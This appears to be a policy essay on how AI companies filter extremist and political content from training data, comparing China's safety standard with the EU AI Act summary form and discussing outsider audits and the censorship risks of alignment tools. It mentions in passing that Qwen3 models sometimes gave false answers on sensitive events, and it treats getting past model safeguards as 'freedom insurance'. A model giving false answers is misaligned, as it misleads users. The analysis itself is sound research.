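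Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a supplier or a ready-made dataset, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not use the source. It repeats the check after collecting the data, then filters the data it keeps using keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods. Staff then examine at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must pass. An automated check must also cover at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of the data checked must pass.

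Extremist text would barely affect the results of these tests. At the rate that Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated for Dolma, 4,000 documents would include about two with extremist narratives or hate speech, and the manual check allows 160 failures. A company could leave all of that text in its corpus and still pass if the other risks were rare enough. The 5 percent rule would probably exclude websites devoted to extremism, but not the think tank or the newsletter service where Nikolaev and Mattheis found single documents.

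The 5 percent rule can also remove a lot of harmless text, because it adds all the risks together and applies to whole sources. If a checker decided that 6 percent of a foreign newspaper's articles harmed China's national image, the company would have to exclude the entire site, including its sports pages and reporting on terrorism.

The appendix on testing calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It sets a minimum of 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to only 2,500, so companies choose most of the list themselves. They have good reason to choose broadly, because the tests of training data count unwanted text that remains but not harmless text that a filter wrongly removed.

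Annotators have to pass an assessment that includes knowledge of the relevant laws, and a second person has to review every label on safety data. Two earlier versions also required companies to give annotators "adequate and reasonable time" for each task, but the final standard omits this requirement. The earlier versions are National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from February, and a May draft with the same title (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI rules.

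Most of the other rules on training data, including the 5 percent limit and the size of the keyword library, are the same in all three versions. The February version also banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. The later rules on data sources omit that clause. This may make little difference, because the 5 percent rule could exclude many of the same websites. The final standard adds to its main text a requirement that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks.

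A companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), also regulates weighting. A company that trains on foreign data must include a reasonable proportion of domestic data in the same batch, though the standard does not define "reasonable". This rule affects what a model learns even if no filter removes the foreign text. Companies must also build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language, and keep records of what they filtered and how.

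The rules require companies to have at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused every political question would not comply. The model has to give acceptable answers to many sensitive questions, which may help explain why Qwen3 models sometimes gave false answers about events they had learned about.

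It is hard to tell how closely companies follow the standard. According to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an introduction to the English translation by the research centre CSET, it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. In some respects, practice may be stricter than the standard. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 account in which China's internet regulator required 5,000 to 10,000 questions that models must refuse, at least ten times the standard's minimum. About half concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

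### What Europe asks companies to describe

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form includes a section for a "general description" of any measures to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, such as blocklists, keywords and classifiers. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" when the data are likely to include illegal content, and gives terrorist content and child sexual abuse material as examples.

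A company could probably fill in the form's section on illegal content with a few sentences. It does not have to say how it defined terrorist content, how many documents it removed or how often the filter was wrong, and it may withhold trade secrets. A company that removes lawful political writing need not mention it in this section. If a company used only part of a public dataset, it has to describe its general approach to choosing that part in another section. A brief description would be enough to cover Olmo 3's routine filters, which removed about 85 percent of its web documents.

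The form requires more detail about websites. Large companies have to list the top tenth of the sites they crawled, ranked by how much content they took. But a ready-made crawl such as Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a company that relies on it only has to name the dataset, not the sites in it. Many sites with extremist text are small, and few of those would appear on such a list anyway.

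Companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although several had released updated models by then. Models on the market before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027.

The Commission has only been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission could use these powers to learn much more about filtering than the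 public form shows, but the public would not necessarily see the answers.

Insiders may provide some of the best evidence, because an engineer who ran a filter would know whether the company's public description of it was accurate. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes a confidential channel that the Commission has opened for people who work with AI providers to report violations.

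### What outsiders can check

Outside these legal requirements, developers decide what to disclose, and their reports vary widely. The Allen Institute describes Olmo 3's filters and publishes its training data, so anyone can search the corpus for a particular text. Reflection's November 2026 report on Beam describes its quality filter in detail but names only two categories of harmful content for removal, and neither covers extremism. OpenAI disclosed its biology filter for gpt-oss. The reports on ten models in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey mentioned no strategy for removing harmful text.

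Anyone with enough computing power can download Beam and test it. According to Reflection, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. An outsider could run a similar test with questions that a teacher or moderator might ask about extremism, and count how often Beam refuses or redirects them. The results would not show whether filtering or post-training caused this behavior.

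Recitation tests give some information about the corpus. A model that reproduces a long and distinctive passage almost certainly trained on a copy of it, but a failure to reproduce the passage is only weak evidence that the corpus lacked it.

Even a published corpus contains only the documents that the filter kept. To judge the filter, outsiders also need the removed documents, or the raw data and the filtering program. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without its word list, which let them show that the list had disproportionately removed minority writing. Companies could make such checks easier by releasing a random sample of what they removed and letting only approved researchers see private or extremist documents.

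### The censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment researchers, who try to make AI safer by making it behave in line with human intentions and values, are unintentionally building tools for censors. Their methods work equally well for anyone's intentions, so a company can use the same technique to make a model withhold bomb-making instructions or a historical fact. Making the methods more precise and harder to get around also makes them more useful to a government that wants to suppress dissent or an owner who wants to promote personal opinions.

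Ball and Hackemann count a restriction as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. Besides China, they cite reports that governments in Vietnam, Russia and Iran have tried to align models with their political agendas, and that the Trump administration has pressed US companies to remove instructions about diversity. They also mention that Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, including some about left-wing violence. The changes that followed apparently came from Grok's hidden instructions, which are much easier to alter than its training data.

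Users would find a filtered corpus harder to get around than hidden instructions. Ball and Hackemann describe a libertarian view in which ways of getting past a model's safeguards are "freedom insurance", like software that gets around internet blocks. Getting past the safeguards doesn't help much if the model never learned the fact a user wants. Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never intended it. Some Western models omit sensitive information when a user writes in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has heavily influenced the text available for training.

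One reply to this argument is that developers can't avoid choosing. An unfiltered web crawl already reflects other people's decisions about what to publish, delete or block, and developers still have to set the share of each source. If every model depends on such choices, criticism should focus on whether outsiders can see them and hold someone responsible.

Ball and Hackemann accept much of this. They don't want alignment research to stop, and they doubt that any model can be completely neutral. They propose giving independent auditors access to companies' data and policies, developing tests that can detect suppressed information without the company's help, and keeping a variety of competing models available. But they point out that transparency laws offer little protection when they don't apply to a company or when the state itself is the censor.

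The Chinese standard is quite open about what it suppresses. It publicly requires companies to remove incitement to subvert state power, and its list of risks is more specific than many companies' reports. Companies must also accept complaints from the public, but a company that restored a forbidden political essay after a complaint would be breaking the standard. The filtering records a company keeps help assessors confirm that it removed enough, which makes it accountable to the state and not to the writer or the reader.

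Disclosure therefore helps most where someone independent can overrule the people who wrote the list. Courts in a democracy can often do this when a government imposes the rules, but they may be less able to when a company slants its own model. Ball and Hackemann note that the First Amendment could partly protect such a company in the United States, so users there would depend more on having other models to choose from.

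### Extremism and dissent

Extremist texts are a hard case for both sides of this argument. A company that has built a classifier to remove praise for terrorism could make it remove calls for political reform instead, just by rewriting the definition in the labelling prompt and running the same programs again. China's rules already count propaganda for terrorism and incitement against the state towards the same 5 percent. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), which introduces a draft of the companion standard, says that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

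The table applies three rules to five kinds of text. The answers come from a plain reading of each rule, and a regulator or company might interpret some of the rules differently.

| Text | Must a company remove it under China's standard? | Does the EU form's section on illegal content cover it? | Would a ban on praise for violence remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group's recruitment pamphlet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
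| An essay calling for a peaceful end to one-party rule in China | Probably, as subversion | No | No |
| A polite essay in favour of expelling an ethnic minority | Yes, as ethnic hatred or discrimination | Depends on hate speech law | No |
| A tribute to the officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 | Unclear | No | Yes, if applied literally |
| A news report that quotes a terrorist | No, but keywords may flag it | No | No, but a classifier may misread it |

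A rule that removes praise for violence would keep the writing of peaceful dissidents, which is a strong reason to prefer it to a rule that removes subversive text. But it would also keep a politely worded argument for expelling a minority, and it would remove a tribute to someone who tried to kill Hitler unless annotators could make an exception for justified violence. Most people would make the exception in that case, but they would disagree much more about armed movements active today, so even this narrow rule requires political judgment.

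A filter can also leave out the safeguards in a careful definition. Nikolaev and Mattheis's prompt, for example, omitted the UK guidance that protects lawful protest. Companies that want outsiders to judge their filters should therefore publish the actual prompt, the threshold and examples of borderline decisions.

Ball and Hackemann are right that filtering works the same way whether or not its target is legitimate. But withholding better filters wouldn't necessarily protect dissidents, because governments can already use word lists and website blocks, and can ban foreign models altogether. Still, a censor who relies on crude filters loses a lot of useful text. A precise filter might remove only the text about one massacre and leave the rest of a country's history intact, so the model would remain useful and fewer people would notice the gap.

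Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describe filtering and careful curation of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open model. They recommend research on filters that many companies could share for weapons-related content and child sexual abuse material. Governments largely agree that both kinds of material are dangerous, but they don't agree about extremism. Whoever defined extremism for a shared filter would decide what many different models learn.
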